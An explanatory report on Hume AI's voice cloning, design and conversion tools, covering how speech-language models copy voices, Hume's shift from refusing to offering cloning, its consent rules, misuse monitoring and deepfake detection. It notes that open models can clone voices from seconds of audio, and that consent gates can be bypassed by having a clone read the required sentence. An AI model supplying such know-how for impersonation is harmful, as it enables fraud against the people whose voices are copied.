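# Hume AI's voice cloning and voice design: how they work, the impersonation risk, and the safeguards

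## What can Hume's tools do with a voice?

Hume AI is a New York company that develops AI for expressive speech. Alan Cowen, a psychologist who had led a research team on emotion and computing at Google, founded it in March 2021, according to the market research firm Contrary Research. The company's two products for generating speech were Octave, a text-to-speech model, and the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), a system for live spoken conversation. Hume scheduled both to close in November 2026.

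Customers could use these products to invent a voice, copy one or swap one for another. Voice design makes a new synthetic voice from a written description, without a recording of a real person. Hume AI's *Octave TTS*, the post that launched the model in February 2025, includes "dramatic medieval knight" among its sample descriptions. Voice cloning makes a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice from a short audio sample, known as the reference recording. Hume AI's *Introducing OCTAVE (Omni-Capable Text and Voice Engine)* (2024), a preview from two months before the launch, presented a clone of the voice of Hume's Lauren Kim, made from a five-second clip. Voice conversion replaces the speaker's voice in a finished recording with another while keeping the words, timing and pronunciation. A film studio could have a French actor perform a line and then give the performance the original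 star's voice. Hume suggested this kind of dubbing in *Octave 2*, its October 2025 announcement of the model's second version.

### How the models produce speech

Octave and EVI 3 (the 2025 version of the conversation system) are speech-language models. Each is one model trained on both text and speech, so that the meaning of the words shapes how they sound. Like a chatbot, such a model divides its input into small units called tokens and repeatedly predicts the next token from those before it. Text splits easily into words and parts of words, but sound needs a codec, which compresses a recording into a string of acoustic tokens and can turn such a string back into sound. *TADA* (Dang, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Hume and Dartmouth College, describes next-token prediction over acoustic tokens as central to recent text-to-speech systems.

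A typical system of this type first converts the script into text tokens. It then places either a written description of the voice or a reference recording in token form, usually with a transcript, before the script. The model predicts speech tokens one at a time, basing each on the voice material, the script and the speech so far, and the codec turns the speech tokens into a waveform. A reference recording works because speakers in the training data rarely change voice halfway through a sentence, so the most probable continuation of a clip is more speech from the same person. The model does not need retraining for each new speaker, so a few seconds of audio can be enough.

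That much is general knowledge about such systems, but Hume has disclosed only some of the specifics for Octave and EVI. Cowen told the technology news site VentureBeat that Octave is built on a language model trained on tens of trillions of tokens. VentureBeat reported that the speech data consisted of millions of hours of public recordings and Hume's own collections, for which survey participants filmed themselves reacting to videos, telling stories and talking with friends and family. The version behind the 2024 preview had three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which is small for a language model. In *Announcing EVI 3 API*, from July 2025, Hume attributed EVI 3's ability to speak in arbitrary voices partly to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better outputs. These announcements don't explain how Octave encodes sound or how it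 turns a description into a voice.

Hume has been far more open about TADA, a separate model that it released for public download in March 2026. TADA addresses the mismatch in length between text and audio. Rao and Liu report in *Opensourcing TADA* that a second of speech takes two or three text tokens but 12.5 to 25 frames of audio. At 3 text tokens and 25 speech tokens a second, a model with room for 2,048 tokens runs out of room after 2,048 ÷ 28, or about 73 seconds. Long strings of audio also make a model more likely to skip or invent words. TADA pairs each text token with one set of acoustic features, so the same space holds 2,048 ÷ 3, or about 682 seconds of speech.

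To clone a voice, TADA first finds when each text token of the transcript occurs in the reference recording. An encoder compresses the sound around each of those moments into a vector, a list of numbers. For each new token, the language model passes its internal state to a second network, which turns random noise into a new vector and a duration, using ten steps in the paper's tests. A decoder turns the vectors into sound, and each vector also goes back into the language model as context for the next one.

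The copied voice can drift from the speaker's over long passages. Dang and colleagues counter this by generating several candidates at each step and converting each into a speaker embedding, a numerical summary of whose voice it resembles. They keep the candidate whose embedding is closest in direction to that of the reference recording. With this check, human listeners rated TADA's copies of expressive speakers at 4.18 out of 5 for similarity, against 4.25 for Index-TTS, the best of the three rival systems in the test. Octave came out a year before TADA and may work differently.

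### Voices from a description

Hume's launch examples for Octave show that a customer could describe a voice in detail or not at all. In one, the model received an auctioneer's script about a porcelain vase, with no description, and generated a voice to suit it. A second version added only the words "English accent". For the third, Hume asked for a "goblin auctioneer with a deep, gruff, booming, gravelly, and guttural voice" and a rough cockney accent. Hume also changed the third script to have the auctioneer sell a young hobbit to orcs, so a listener cannot tell how much of the voice came from the description and how much from the script.

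A developer could describe a voice in up to 1,000 characters and get up to five results per request, VentureBeat reported. The developer could then save a result as a named voice, so that a character in an audiobook, for example, sounded the same throughout. Developers could also add acting instructions, short directions that changed the delivery of a line but kept the same voice. Hume demonstrated them with the line "Are you serious?", which Octave spoke in a whisper, calmly, with disgust, in anger and in pained shock.

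To show that Octave did this well, Hume ran its own comparison with ElevenLabs, the best-known company in the field. Hume's staff wrote 120 voice descriptions, had Google's Gemini model write dialogue for each, and generated three samples per description with Octave and three with ElevenLabs' voice design tool. Then 180 people compared pairs of samples without knowing which tool had produced which. They preferred Octave for audio quality in 71.6% of trials, for fit with the description in 57.7%, and for naturalness in 51.7%.

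The first of those is a clear win, but the last is close to an even split. A result 1.7 points above 50% needs about 3,300 independent judgements, or some 18 per rater, to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and Hume's post includes neither the number of trials nor a margin of error. Hume also chose the descriptions and the competing system. The comparison covered only designed voices, so it doesn't measure how faithfully Octave copies a real one.

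### Voices from a recording

Hume has given different figures for how much audio it needs to clone a voice. In its December 2024 preview, it said as little as five seconds was enough, even from a noisy recording. It repeated that figure in its February 2025 launch post, though cloning was not yet on sale. In July 2025, Hume opened cloning to customers, which it had ruled out the year before, and said it needed 30 seconds or less. For Octave 2 that October, it demonstrated a Japanese and a Korean voice, each cloned from 15 seconds of a native speaker.

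Five seconds was the shortest clip that Hume claimed would work, 30 seconds was a comfortable upper limit for paying users, and 15 seconds was the length of two demonstration recordings, so these numbers don't show a trend. Clips this short are ordinary for the technology. Kyutai (2025), a French laboratory, released a speech model that takes its voice from a ten-second sample, though it withheld the cloning function to prevent abuse.

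Cloning a voice took the customer a minute or two. According to Hume AI's developer guide, *Voice Cloning*, the process began in the voice library on the company's website. A user could either read a series of lines aloud from the screen, in a session of under 30 seconds, or upload an existing audio file and confirm in a form that they had the right to clone it. The finished clone then appeared in the user's list of voices, ready for use in Octave or EVI.

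Hume has consistently claimed to copy more than a voice's timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people singing the same note. It said its 2024 preview also copied "personality", which it defined as language, accent, expressions and underlying disposition. In July 2025, it promised to copy rhythm, tone and "aspects of the speaker's personality". The model generates both the words and the sound, so it can continue a recording in a similar manner of speaking as well as a similar voice, as the preview did with a conference talk by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever.

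Still, a few seconds of speech hold little information about anyone's disposition, so most of such a personality must be the model's guess at how a person with that voice tends to talk. Guesswork is clear in one of Hume's own Octave 2 examples, in which the clone of the Japanese speaker read English with an accent that the description of the source recording didn't mention. Hume supported its claim about personality with audio samples but published no measurements with them. The listening tests for TADA also covered only voice similarity and the naturalness of the speech, not personality.

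Developers could also use a clone for live conversation in EVI. EVI 3 took in the user's speech and generated the words and sound of its reply together, in whatever voice the developer had chosen. Hume wrote that earlier speech-language models, including its own EVI 2, needed fine-tuning, a further round of training, to speak expressively in an arbitrary voice. EVI 3 did not, so a clone could be used in a live call as soon as it was made. Contrary Research put the practical delay between the end of the user's sentence and the reply at 1.2 seconds.

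Developers could connect EVI 3 to an outside language model, such as Claude or Gemini, to supply part of each reply. EVI 3 spoke the opening, and the outside model provided the rest as soon as it was ready. EVI 4 mini, which Hume launched alongside Octave 2, relied on an outside model to write its replies entirely. A clone in that version kept the speaker's voice and delivery, but its opinions and phrasing came from the outside model and the developer's instructions to it.

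### Voice conversion

Voice conversion carries a human performer's pauses and emphasis over into the new voice, whereas with cloning the user types a line and the model generates the delivery. When Hume announced voice conversion, it used the feature to recreate what it called a "classic film quote". It then used a second new tool, phoneme editing, which adjusts the individual sounds within a word, to make the speaker say "leviaso". Hume did not name the film, but the word looks like a scrambling of "leviosa", from a much-quoted scene in the first Harry Potter film. Hume says such an edit would have been difficult or impossible with typed text alone.

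Neither voice conversion nor phoneme editing was available on launch day, 1 October 2025. The news site TestingCatalog reported that both would arrive shortly, and voice conversion did. Hume AI's *Voice Conversion*, a later developer guide, describes a working version that accepted between 12 seconds and three minutes of speech. The target could be a voice from Hume's library or one of the customer's own, which would include a clone. Phoneme editing is harder to trace. Hume AI's product page, *Octave*, did not list it as a feature in August 2026, and the only phoneme feature it listed was timestamps for individual phonemes.

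### What is on offer in late 2026

The same product page still invited visitors to clone any voice from a sample. According to Hume's guide, access to cloning depended on the customer's subscription tier, but the guide didn't list which tiers included it and referred users to their billing page. In January 2026, subscriptions ranged from a free tier to $500 a month, with custom terms for large companies.

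By late October, Hume AI had announced on *Voice*, the entry page to its voice documentation, that it would end access to both its text-to-speech and EVI services on 13 November 2026 and then permanently delete the data in customers' accounts. If Hume kept to that date, none of its plans now includes cloning, voice design or voice conversion.

The closure followed a change in Hume's business. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reports that Cowen and several engineers left for Google DeepMind in January 2026 as part of a licensing agreement. Andrew Ettinger, previously chief revenue officer of the data company Appen, succeeded Cowen. HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026) links his appointment to an expansion of Hume's research infrastructure business. Hume now sells training data and evaluation to other developers of voice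 models, and in its closure notice it directed departing customers to its own benchmark of rival products.

Part of that benchmark grades cloning. According to Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026), Hume had eleven models copy the same 25 voices in September 2026 and paid listeners to rate the results. A model from the company Cartesia was rated the most natural but ranked eighth for sounding like the original speaker.

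Anyone who accepts the licence terms can download TADA, one of Hume's cloning tools, and run it on their own hardware without using the company's servers. The sample code in the public repository, Hume AI's *TADA*, needs only a reference clip, ideally with its transcript, and new text to speak. The model-sharing site Hugging Face also hosted a demonstration, still running in August 2026, that produced cloned speech from a short audio prompt in a web browser. TADA was trained only to continue speech, so a developer who wanted its clones to hold a conversation would have to train it further or connect it to a separate chatbot.

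## Why did Hume first refuse to offer voice cloning, then release it?

Hume deliberately left voice cloning out of EVI 2, the second version of its conversation system, which launched in September 2024. In *Introducing EVI 2, our new foundational AI voice model*, Cowen wrote that the model was "incapable of cloning voices without modifications to its code", because Hume believed cloning had "unique risks". Ten months later Hume was offering cloning to customers, and in March 2026 it released a publicly downloadable model that could also clone voices.

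### The block in EVI 2

Cowen explained the block only briefly, saying that Hume controlled the characteristics that identify a speaker "at the model architecture level", which forced the model to adopt one voice at a time and keep it across sessions. The purpose was probably to stop EVI 2 from copying voices it heard. Such models continue whatever audio they receive, so a recording of a stranger, or even the caller's own speech, could pull the output towards that person's voice. If the architecture sets the speaker's identity separately from the conversation, a customer can't supply a recording for the model to copy.

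The word "incapable" applied to the product on sale, but the underlying model could copy voices. Cowen told VentureBeat (2024), "We can clone voices with our model, of course". Hume held the feature back, he said, because it was "such a high risk and the benefits are often unclear", and the company had no plans to offer it. Tom's Guide's *I just had a conversation with Hume's new AI voice assistant*, from the same launch, also said that EVI 2 could clone voices but Hume had restricted this. Customers reached EVI 2 through Hume's servers and could not change its code, so only Hume could remove the restriction.

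What customers got was a way to adjust Hume's existing voices on scales such as gender, nasality and pitch. Cowen told VentureBeat that creating new personalities seemed to excite developers more than copying specific voices did. Before the end of the year, Hume expanded the idea into a feature called Voice Control, which it presented in Hume AI's *Introducing Voice Control* as customisation "without the risks of voice cloning". It had ten sliders:

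- masculine/feminine
- assertiveness
- buoyancy
- confidence
- enthusiasm
- nasality
- relaxedness
- smoothness
- tepidity
- tightness

Each quality could be set from -100 to 100, and 0 left the base voice unchanged. Many of these qualities occur together in real speakers, so Hume developed a method for changing one while mostly preserving the others. The company warned that extreme combinations could still sound bad.

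Someone could in principle adjust the sliders until a base voice resembled a real person, but the match probably wouldn't be very close. Hume AI argued that people hear far more in a voice than they can describe, which is how a parent can pick out their own child among the voices in a playground. Ten sliders can't reproduce that much detail, so the claim of lower risk was reasonable, though Hume offered no test of it.

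### Clones of real people

On 23 December 2024, three months after Cowen said there were no plans for cloning, Hume previewed Octave with a set of cloned voices, including Ilya Sutskever's. Hume took a recording of Sutskever's talk at that year's NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and had Octave continue it in the same voice with new words. Hume then added a recording of Cowen and used the cloned voice to reply to him.

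The other examples included the two hosts of NotebookLM, a Google tool that generates podcast-style discussions. Octave copied both voices from a single recording and continued their conversation, with an interjection from Hume's Moses Oh. It also continued a demonstration of OpenAI's voice assistant.

Hume did not say that any of these speakers had agreed. Its own staff presumably had, but it is unclear whether Hume asked Sutskever. Hume labelled the clips as generated, so they were not audio deepfakes passed off as real. But they showed that a few seconds of a public talk were enough to generate new speech in a well-known person's voice, the kind of use that had made cloning seem risky in September. The NotebookLM hosts are a milder case because listeners know them as characters in a product.

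Hume described its release of Octave as cautious. It gave "trusted partners" a limited version to evaluate for safety and effectiveness, and planned wider access in the coming months. When Octave went on sale in February 2025, customers could design voices but not clone them. Hume first announced EVI 3 on 29 May, according to TestingCatalog's *Hume AI released EVI 3 a new personalized voice AI model* (2025), and again emphasized voices that users created from text prompts.

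Hume released voice cloning in July 2025, when it opened EVI 3 to developers. EVI 2 had to keep to one voice identity, but Hume advertised that EVI 3 could speak with any voice, "real or designed". By then customers had designed more than 200,000 voices on the platform, so Cowen had been right that many people wanted customisation. Hume announced cloning in the same post as the EVI 3 release, without mentioning consent, safeguards, the partners' safety evaluations or its earlier refusal.

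### Cowen's reasons

Cowen discussed the refusal in an interview with the technology site Tom's Guide, published as *AI voice cloning is exploding*. In a demonstration on the call, a clone of the comedian Ricky Gervais told a joke about voice cloning, and a clone of Audrey Hepburn gave opinions on AI. The article doesn't mention permission for either. Hepburn died in 1993, so any permission for her voice would have had to come from her heirs or another rights holder.

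Cowen said Hume had decided against cloning early on because of the risks, but changed its mind because "so many people with legitimate use cases" had approached the company. His examples were live translation, dubbing, making content more accessible, using one's own voice to read scripts, and helping celebrities reach their fans.

Some of these benefits require a clone. An invented voice would not help an actor who wants to be heard in another language in their own voice. On accessibility, the Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026) reports that two researchers from University College London and the University of Roehampton found voice clones easier to understand in noise than the people they copied. That comparison doesn't show whether a designed voice would be just as clear. If it would, a listener who only needs clear speech would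 not need a clone.

The requests are therefore some evidence of the benefits, which Cowen had called "often unclear" in 2024, but they don't address his concern that the risk was high. Customers who ask for cloning expect to gain from it, while the victims of an impersonation may never have dealt with Hume, so a count of customer requests leaves them out. Cowen did not give Tom's Guide an estimate of the benefits or the harm.

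In nearly every example on Cowen's list, the voice to be cloned belongs to the customer or someone working with the customer, who could record a statement of consent in under a minute. Legitimate demand is therefore a good argument for cloning people who have agreed to it, but a much weaker one for letting users upload a recording of anybody.

Cowen also said he had no doubt that within six months some bad actor would have "something like this technology", and warned that "we need to be careful of that". Tom's Guide presented this as part of why Hume felt it had to build the technology. On that reading, the argument is that refusing to sell cloning protects few people if criminals can soon get it elsewhere.

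The forecast was, if anything, too slow. *ClonEval* (Christop, Kuczyński and Kubis, 2025) presented a benchmark for voice cloning in April, three months before Hume's release, with results for a selection of open-source models. *VoxCPM* (2025) followed in September, two months after the release. It describes a cloning model with half a billion parameters, whose developers made the code and the model public. The model could generate ten seconds of speech in as little as 1.7 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Cowen may have had more in mind than copying a voice, since EVI 3 could also hold a live conversation in it. But a scammer doesn't need that feature built in, because they can type out the lines or connect the cloned voice to a chatbot.

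Cowen's position is in tension with his claims in the same interview that Hume was "at the forefront of this technology" and that EVI 3 took it "to the next step". If EVI 3 was ahead, then by his own estimate its release could give bad actors a new capability up to six months early. The open models of 2025 suggest that EVI 3 had little or no lead in plain voice copying, in which case the release added less danger but also offered less that was new.

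### How well other models copy a voice

Hume later produced some of the best evidence on this question with its benchmark of cloning models, the Voice Replication Leaderboard. It released the benchmark on 10 September 2026 with an announcement that Releasebot reproduced. Eleven models had to copy 25 reference voices. Five were standard recordings, from archives of public figures and from conversational American speech. Another five were expressive, covering anger, fear, happiness, sadness and calm. The other 15 represented different accents, six from native varieties of English and nine non-native. As with the earlier demonstrations, Hume did not say whether the public figures had given permission.

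Each model generated 175 clips, reading seven prompts in each voice. Three paid raters judged every clip without knowing which model had made it. They heard the reference recording first, then scored the clip from 1 to 5 on how much it sounded like the same speaker.

| Model | Same-speaker result |
|---|---|
| VoxCPM2 | 4.21, first |
| LongCat | second |
| Cartesia sonic-3.6-beta | 3.63, eighth |
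| Inworld TTS-2 | 3.62, ninth |
| ElevenLabs Eleven v3 | 2.91, last |

A separate software measure of similarity also put VoxCPM2 and LongCat in the top two places, in the opposite order, and ElevenLabs last. The exact ranks should be read with some caution, because Hume gave each of the three groups of voices equal weight, so one expressive voice counted three times as much as one accented voice, and the announcement included no margins of error for the scores. The 1.3-point gap between first and last is much less likely to be due to chance than the 0.01-point gap between eighth and ninth.

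The winner is a model that anyone can download. *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a two-billion-parameter successor to VoxCPM that supports 30 languages and was trained on more than two million hours of speech. It offers voice design and voice cloning. The developers released the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use the model for any purpose, including commercial ones. The sample code for OpenBMB's *VoxCPM2* takes a line of text and the location of a recording, then saves audio of the cloned voice speaking that line.

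Higgs Audio v3, which finished in the top four, can also be downloaded, although Boson AI's *Higgs TTS 3* limits it to research and non-commercial use. So by September 2026, a criminal whom Hume turned away could have downloaded the top-rated model on Hume's own leaderboard for free. The test doesn't show how often such a clone would fool a relative on the telephone, because the raters scored resemblance and knew they were comparing two clips. It also describes the market 14 months after Hume's decision. The evidence for July 2025 comes from the open models that Christop and colleagues tested.

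All this reduces the harm that one more supplier adds, but doesn't eliminate it. Running an open model takes suitable hardware and some confidence with code, while Hume's website needed only a browser and a minute or two. Some people who would clone a colleague's voice on impulse would not install software to do it. Checks are still useful when cloning is available elsewhere, because a company that hosts a cloning service can stop misuse on its own servers. There would be no checks at all if every supplier skipped them on the grounds that people could go to another supplier.

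### TADA

Hume gave up that kind of control with TADA, which it released for download on 10 March 2026. The announcement, in TestingCatalog's *Hume AI releases its first open source TTS model TADA* (2026), called it Hume's first open-source text-to-speech model. Cowen had left for Google DeepMind by then, though he co-wrote the TADA paper.

Dang and colleagues tested TADA on a "voice cloning benchmark". Their paper discloses that they used AI tools to polish the text, but it has no section on how people might misuse the model. Rao and Liu, who announced the release on Hume's blog, recommended TADA for phones and other devices because it needs no connection to a cloud service. They did not discuss consent or impersonation. Hume AI's *MLX-TADA-3B*, the model card for a version that runs on Apple computers, includes instructions for using the model offline but also has no section on misuse.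 The download is about 8.9 gigabytes, and a compressed version needs about 6 gigabytes of memory, so an ordinary laptop can run it.

TADA is subject to a consent rule from Meta. Hume built TADA on Meta's language model Llama 3.2, so the weights carry the Llama licence, which users must accept before they start. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 prohibits "impersonating another individual without consent, authorization, or legal right", as well as fraud and presenting the model's output as human-generated. Hume's own code is under the MIT licence, which has no such conditions. In the repository, Dang and colleagues tell users that they must comply with Meta's terms, but do not explain the terms on impersonation.

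Neither company can see whether users comply. When a customer cloned a voice on Hume's platform, the recording and script passed through Hume's servers, so Hume could inspect them, refuse the request or close the account. With TADA, both stay on the user's computer, and Hume can't recall downloaded copies. The block in EVI 2 depended on customers being unable to modify the code, but TADA users can delete any check in the code they download. The page where Dang and colleagues share the model has shown about 31,400 downloads of the smaller version, though downloads don't measure how many people use TADA or what they use it for.

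TADA probably added little to what a determined impostor could already do, since free models with similar or better scores for voice likeness existed when it came out. But Hume could have shared its research without including cloning. Kyutai, for example, had withheld the part of its model that turns a recording into a new voice. Hume published the equivalent part of TADA, the encoder, along with the rest.

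## What do Hume's rules and safeguards require?

Hume's rules let a customer clone a person's voice only with that person's consent. But in the process Hume documented, the customer vouched for that consent, and Hume described no step for checking it with the speaker.

### The rules on consent

The central rule is in Hume AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which prohibits impersonating people without permission and separately prohibits voice outputs that "replicate others without clear, affirmative consent". The ban on replicas is broader because it applies even when nobody is fooled. A customer who cloned a friend's voice as a joke, and told every listener, would still need the friend's consent. Hume last updated the policy on 15 July 2025. Plushcap's *Hume Blog*, an index of the company's posts, dates the cloning announcement to 17 July.

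The policy doesn't define what counts as clear, affirmative consent. A customer couldn't tell from it whether consent to one project covers the next, or who can consent on behalf of someone who has died, such as Audrey Hepburn.

Customers must also disclose when they use AI agents in interactions. This rule covers an EVI agent that answers phone calls in a cloned voice, but perhaps not a voicemail message made with Octave, since no agent takes part in a conversation. A customer could comply by telling callers that they are speaking to an AI, without saying that the voice is cloned from a real person.

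If a customer breaks the rules, Hume can remove content, suspend or close the account, and report illegal activity to the authorities. Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) also bar anyone who loses an account for a breach from opening another under a different name. Neither document sets out a procedure for non-customers to report that someone has cloned their voice.

Hume's terms ban impersonation as a type of fraud and place the legal risk of cloning on the customer. By uploading a recording, the customer warrants that they hold the necessary rights and consents, and that using the recording won't violate anyone's privacy or right of publicity (control over the commercial use of one's identity). If the cloned person sues Hume, the customer must cover Hume's legal costs and any damages. This gives an established business good reason to get the speaker's written consent, but it does little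 to deter a scammer using a false name, because Hume would struggle to find them.

These terms date from 5 October 2026, less than six weeks before the planned closure of Octave and EVI. Customers who made clones in 2025 may have accepted different wording.

### Training on the speaker's voice

Under the same terms, the customer gives Hume a perpetual, worldwide licence to use customer data to train its models and develop new products. Customer data includes uploads and outputs, so the licence covers the reference recording and every clip the clone produces. Hume can also transfer the licence to another company.

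If an employee lets a colleague clone their voice for one training video, the colleague, as Hume's customer, promises Hume that the employee has consented to all of this, though the employee may never have seen the terms. The licence continues after the contract ends. Hume's planned deletion of account data would remove the stored recording, but not what a model had already learned from it.

Hume AI's *API Data Usage Policy* (2023) took the opposite position, stating that the company did not train its own models on data that customers submitted. Hume AI's *Privacy*, a page for developers, states that for EVI, Hume trained on anonymized data by default but let customers opt out. The October 2026 terms don't mention an opt-out. Even where one existed, only the customer, not the speaker, could use it. Speech is also harder to anonymize than text, because people can recognize a friend's voice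 without a name attached.

Hume AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) adds little protection here. It excludes content that Hume processes for business customers, such as those using its API (the interface through which developers' software connects to Hume's models), and leaves that content to the customer agreements. The employee's protection therefore depends on a contract between Hume and the customer, to which the employee is not a party.

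### The Hume Initiative's guidelines

Hume also requires customers to follow the ethical guidelines of The Hume Initiative, a body that it set up to steer the development of "empathic AI". Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* apply this requirement to every commercial application that uses its APIs, and the cloning guide applies it to anyone who uploads a recording. The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* are:

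- **Beneficence:** the benefits of a technology should substantially outweigh its costs to individuals and society.
- **Emotional primacy:** the technology should serve people's emotional well-being and not treat emotion as a means to an end.
- **Scientific legitimacy:** rigorous research should support claims about what the technology can do and what it costs.
- **Inclusivity:** all demographic and cultural groups should have access to the benefits without bearing unequal costs.
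- **Transparency:** the people affected should have the information they need to make informed decisions.
- **Consent:** developers should deploy the technology only with the informed consent of the people it affects.

The consent principle is stricter than the Acceptable Use Policy in two ways. It calls for "ongoing" consent, which suggests that an employee who agreed to a clone could later withdraw. Hume's cloning guide includes no procedure for withdrawing consent. The principle also protects everyone the technology affects, which would include people who hear the clone. They can't give informed consent to a call unless they know the voice is cloned.

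It is unclear whether the principles were meant to cover cloning. The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* cover technology "explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion". EVI clearly qualifies, because it responds to the caller's tone of voice. A clone reading a fixed script in Octave may not, because Octave takes its cues from the text and there may be no listener to respond to. Hume's cloning guide applies the guidelines to uploads anyway, but they offer little practical direction on copying a voice.

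The initiative's list of unsupported uses is more specific. AOL's 2024 feature *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?* reported that the list included manipulation and deception, such as deepfakes. Cowen told the reporter that developers could deploy an application only if it was on the list of supported uses. The initiative's own wording is less strict and encourages developers with an unlisted application to get in touch. A ban on deepfakes would rule out scams but would still allow an openly labelled clone of someone who had agreed to it.

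The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* acknowledges that empathic AI could "help create more convincing deepfakes". It credits the guidelines to an 11-member ethics committee that includes Cowen but consists mostly of outside academics, lawyers and technologists. The published guidelines don't give the committee power to approve Hume's products or investigate complaints, so enforcement was up to Hume.

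### Cloning a colleague's voice

Hume's cloning guide shows how these rules worked in practice. For example, a customer who wants a willing colleague's voice for a training video can use the guided recording and have the colleague read the lines on the screen.

The written steps for this method don't include a consent statement from either the customer or the colleague. Reading the lines aloud is some evidence that the colleague is taking part, but they might believe they are recording only a single narration. Hume AI also doesn't describe any check that the spoken words match the lines on the screen. Without one, the customer could play an old recording of the colleague into the microphone.

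If the customer uploads a file instead, the colleague doesn't need to be there. The customer completes only a consent attestation, which gives Hume the customer's word that the colleague agreed. The guide doesn't mention messaging the colleague or comparing the file with a statement in the colleague's own voice.

The form's wording leaves another gap. The Acceptable Use Policy requires the speaker's consent, but the guide refers to "rights or consent". A company that owns the copyright in an old training video might honestly believe it has the right to upload the soundtrack, even if the narrator never agreed to a clone.

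Some other companies verify consent by requiring evidence from the speaker. To create a custom voice with OpenAI, a developer must supply both a voice sample and a recording of the speaker reading a set consent statement. Hugging Face has demonstrated a "consent gate" that gives the speaker a new sentence to read and unlocks cloning only if speech recognition detects the right words. A service can also compare the speaker embeddings of the consent statement and the voice sample to check that they come from the same person.

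Any of these methods would stop a customer who had only an old recording of the colleague, because it wouldn't contain the required sentence. An impostor could get around them by cloning the colleague with a free tool and having that clone read the sentence, but this takes extra effort and nobody could do it by mistake.

Other voice cloning companies also relied on the customer's word about consent. Four of the six voice cloning products that Consumer Reports examined in March 2025 let its testers clone a voice from publicly available audio without a technical check on consent. Hume was not among the six because it did not yet sell cloning.

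### Designed voices that resemble real people

Voice design uses no reference recording, so Hume has no obvious point at which to ask for consent. A ZDNET reviewer, in an article republished by Jikguard, asked EVI 3 for a world-weary, witty character who had a working-class British accent "à la Michael Caine" and believed the Earth was flat. The resulting character argued passionately for a flat Earth in a voice the reviewer called lyrical and full of energy.

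The reviewer did not say that the voice sounded like Caine, and "full of energy" is quite different from world-weary. It is also unclear whether the reviewer included Caine's name in the request or only used it in the article to help readers imagine the accent. So the test is weak evidence that voice design can imitate a particular actor. If EVI 3 did accept the name, the test shows that a user could at least ask for such an imitation.

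The Acceptable Use Policy bans unauthorized replicas however a customer makes them, so it would cover a successful imitation made from a text description. Hume could support that rule by refusing descriptions that name real people, but neither the policy nor the terms mention such a filter. The risk is mainly to celebrities, because a model may have learned their voices from public recordings. A description of an unknown colleague would probably produce only a rough likeness.

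Closing an account is also a weaker penalty if people can use the tool without one. Tom's Guide's *You can build your own AI voice from scratch with Hume* told readers they could try EVI 3 for free and recommended an account because it unlocked more features.

### Monitoring for misuse

Hume relied on the customer's word when a clone was made, so its main technical safeguard applied afterwards. Cowen told Tom's Guide in 2025 that Hume analysed every conversation and scored the likelihood of several kinds of misuse, including scams and impersonation without permission. Hume could then cut off the user's access. Cowen said the company was still improving the system.

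Such a system can catch some scams from the words alone, for example when a voice claiming to be from a bank asks for a password. Unauthorized cloning is much harder to detect, because a clone sounds the same whether or not the speaker agreed to it. Hume could compare new clones with recordings of famous people, but Cowen did not mention this, and it would not protect the colleague in the training video.

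Cowen referred only to conversations, which suggests he meant EVI. It is unclear whether Hume also checked Octave recordings, which a scammer could save and play over the phone. EVI customers could turn off the storage of transcripts and voice recordings. Hume could still have scored those calls as they happened, but it would have had no recording to check if a victim complained later.

Cowen did not give error rates, the number of closed accounts or an example of a case the system had caught. Error rates matter a great deal when misuse is rare. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations were scams, a monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones would flag 90 scams and 999 innocent conversations. About 92% of its alarms would be false. Hume would then need people to review the alarms, or it would cut off many honest customers.

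Outsiders can't easily supply the missing figures, because Hume AI's October 2026 terms forbid customers to publish benchmarks or performance information about the service, or to conduct "any security or vulnerability test". A researcher could breach the terms by uploading a politician's speech to see whether Hume would block the clone, or by publishing the success rate. Other software companies have similar clauses, and a ban on security testing can help to keep a service stable. But Hume publishes rankings of its rivals' models, and the restrictions conflict with The Hume Initiative's principles, which call for replicable studies and say that developers should let affected people "observe and study" an AI system's behaviour.

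### Marking and detecting synthetic speech

A watermark can also help listeners identify synthetic speech after it has left Hume's servers, using a signal that people can't hear but software can detect. Neither Hume's Acceptable Use Policy nor its terms mention watermarks.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Those who use such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. As adopted in 2024, the Act had both duties start in August 2026. Hume's rule that customers disclose their AI agents would not satisfy the provider's duty to mark the audio.

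Hume has instead publicized its work with companies that detect deepfakes. In August 2025 it announced a partnership with Reality Defender, which sells detection tools to businesses and governments. Greene, in *Preventing Harmful Deepfakes with Hume's EVI*, explains that Reality Defender uses EVI to generate large sets of synthetic speech and trains its detectors on them. A detector can miss speech from a generator it has never encountered, so access to new models before their release could help Reality Defender detect their output. Colman, in *Reality Defender Partners with Hume AI to Advance Responsible Voice AI*, wrote that the company would get this early access. But Hume had opened cloning to customers about six weeks before the announcement, so early access would mainly help with later models.

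Hume announced a similar arrangement with the security company Revelum in October 2025. *Revelum x Hume* (Greene, 2025) describes a demonstration in which "Jake", a synthetic caller using EVI, tells customer support that an AI assistant accidentally changed and deleted his password. Revelum's software flags the voice, and the support agent arranges to call the customer back. The callback is itself a useful defence, because even an impostor with a perfect clone won't receive the call if the agent dials the number already on file.

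Neither of Greene's posts includes figures for how many fakes the detectors catch or how many real callers they wrongly flag. Both companies sell to institutions, so their tools could protect a bank's call centre but not a parent who gets a call from someone using a clone of their child's voice.

Hume AI's *Audio Decisions API*, released in November 2026, estimates how human raters would answer questions about a recording. A developer submits the recording with questions in plain language and gets probabilities in return. The documentation doesn't rule out the question "Is this voice AI-generated?", but an answer of 0.13 would mean that about 13% of raters would say yes, not that the voice has a 13% chance of being synthetic. A clone good enough to fool most listeners should therefore get a low score. The tool can help a developer learn how natural a voice sounds, but it is of little use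 for exposing a convincing fake.

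## What misuse is feared, and how have outsiders judged Hume?

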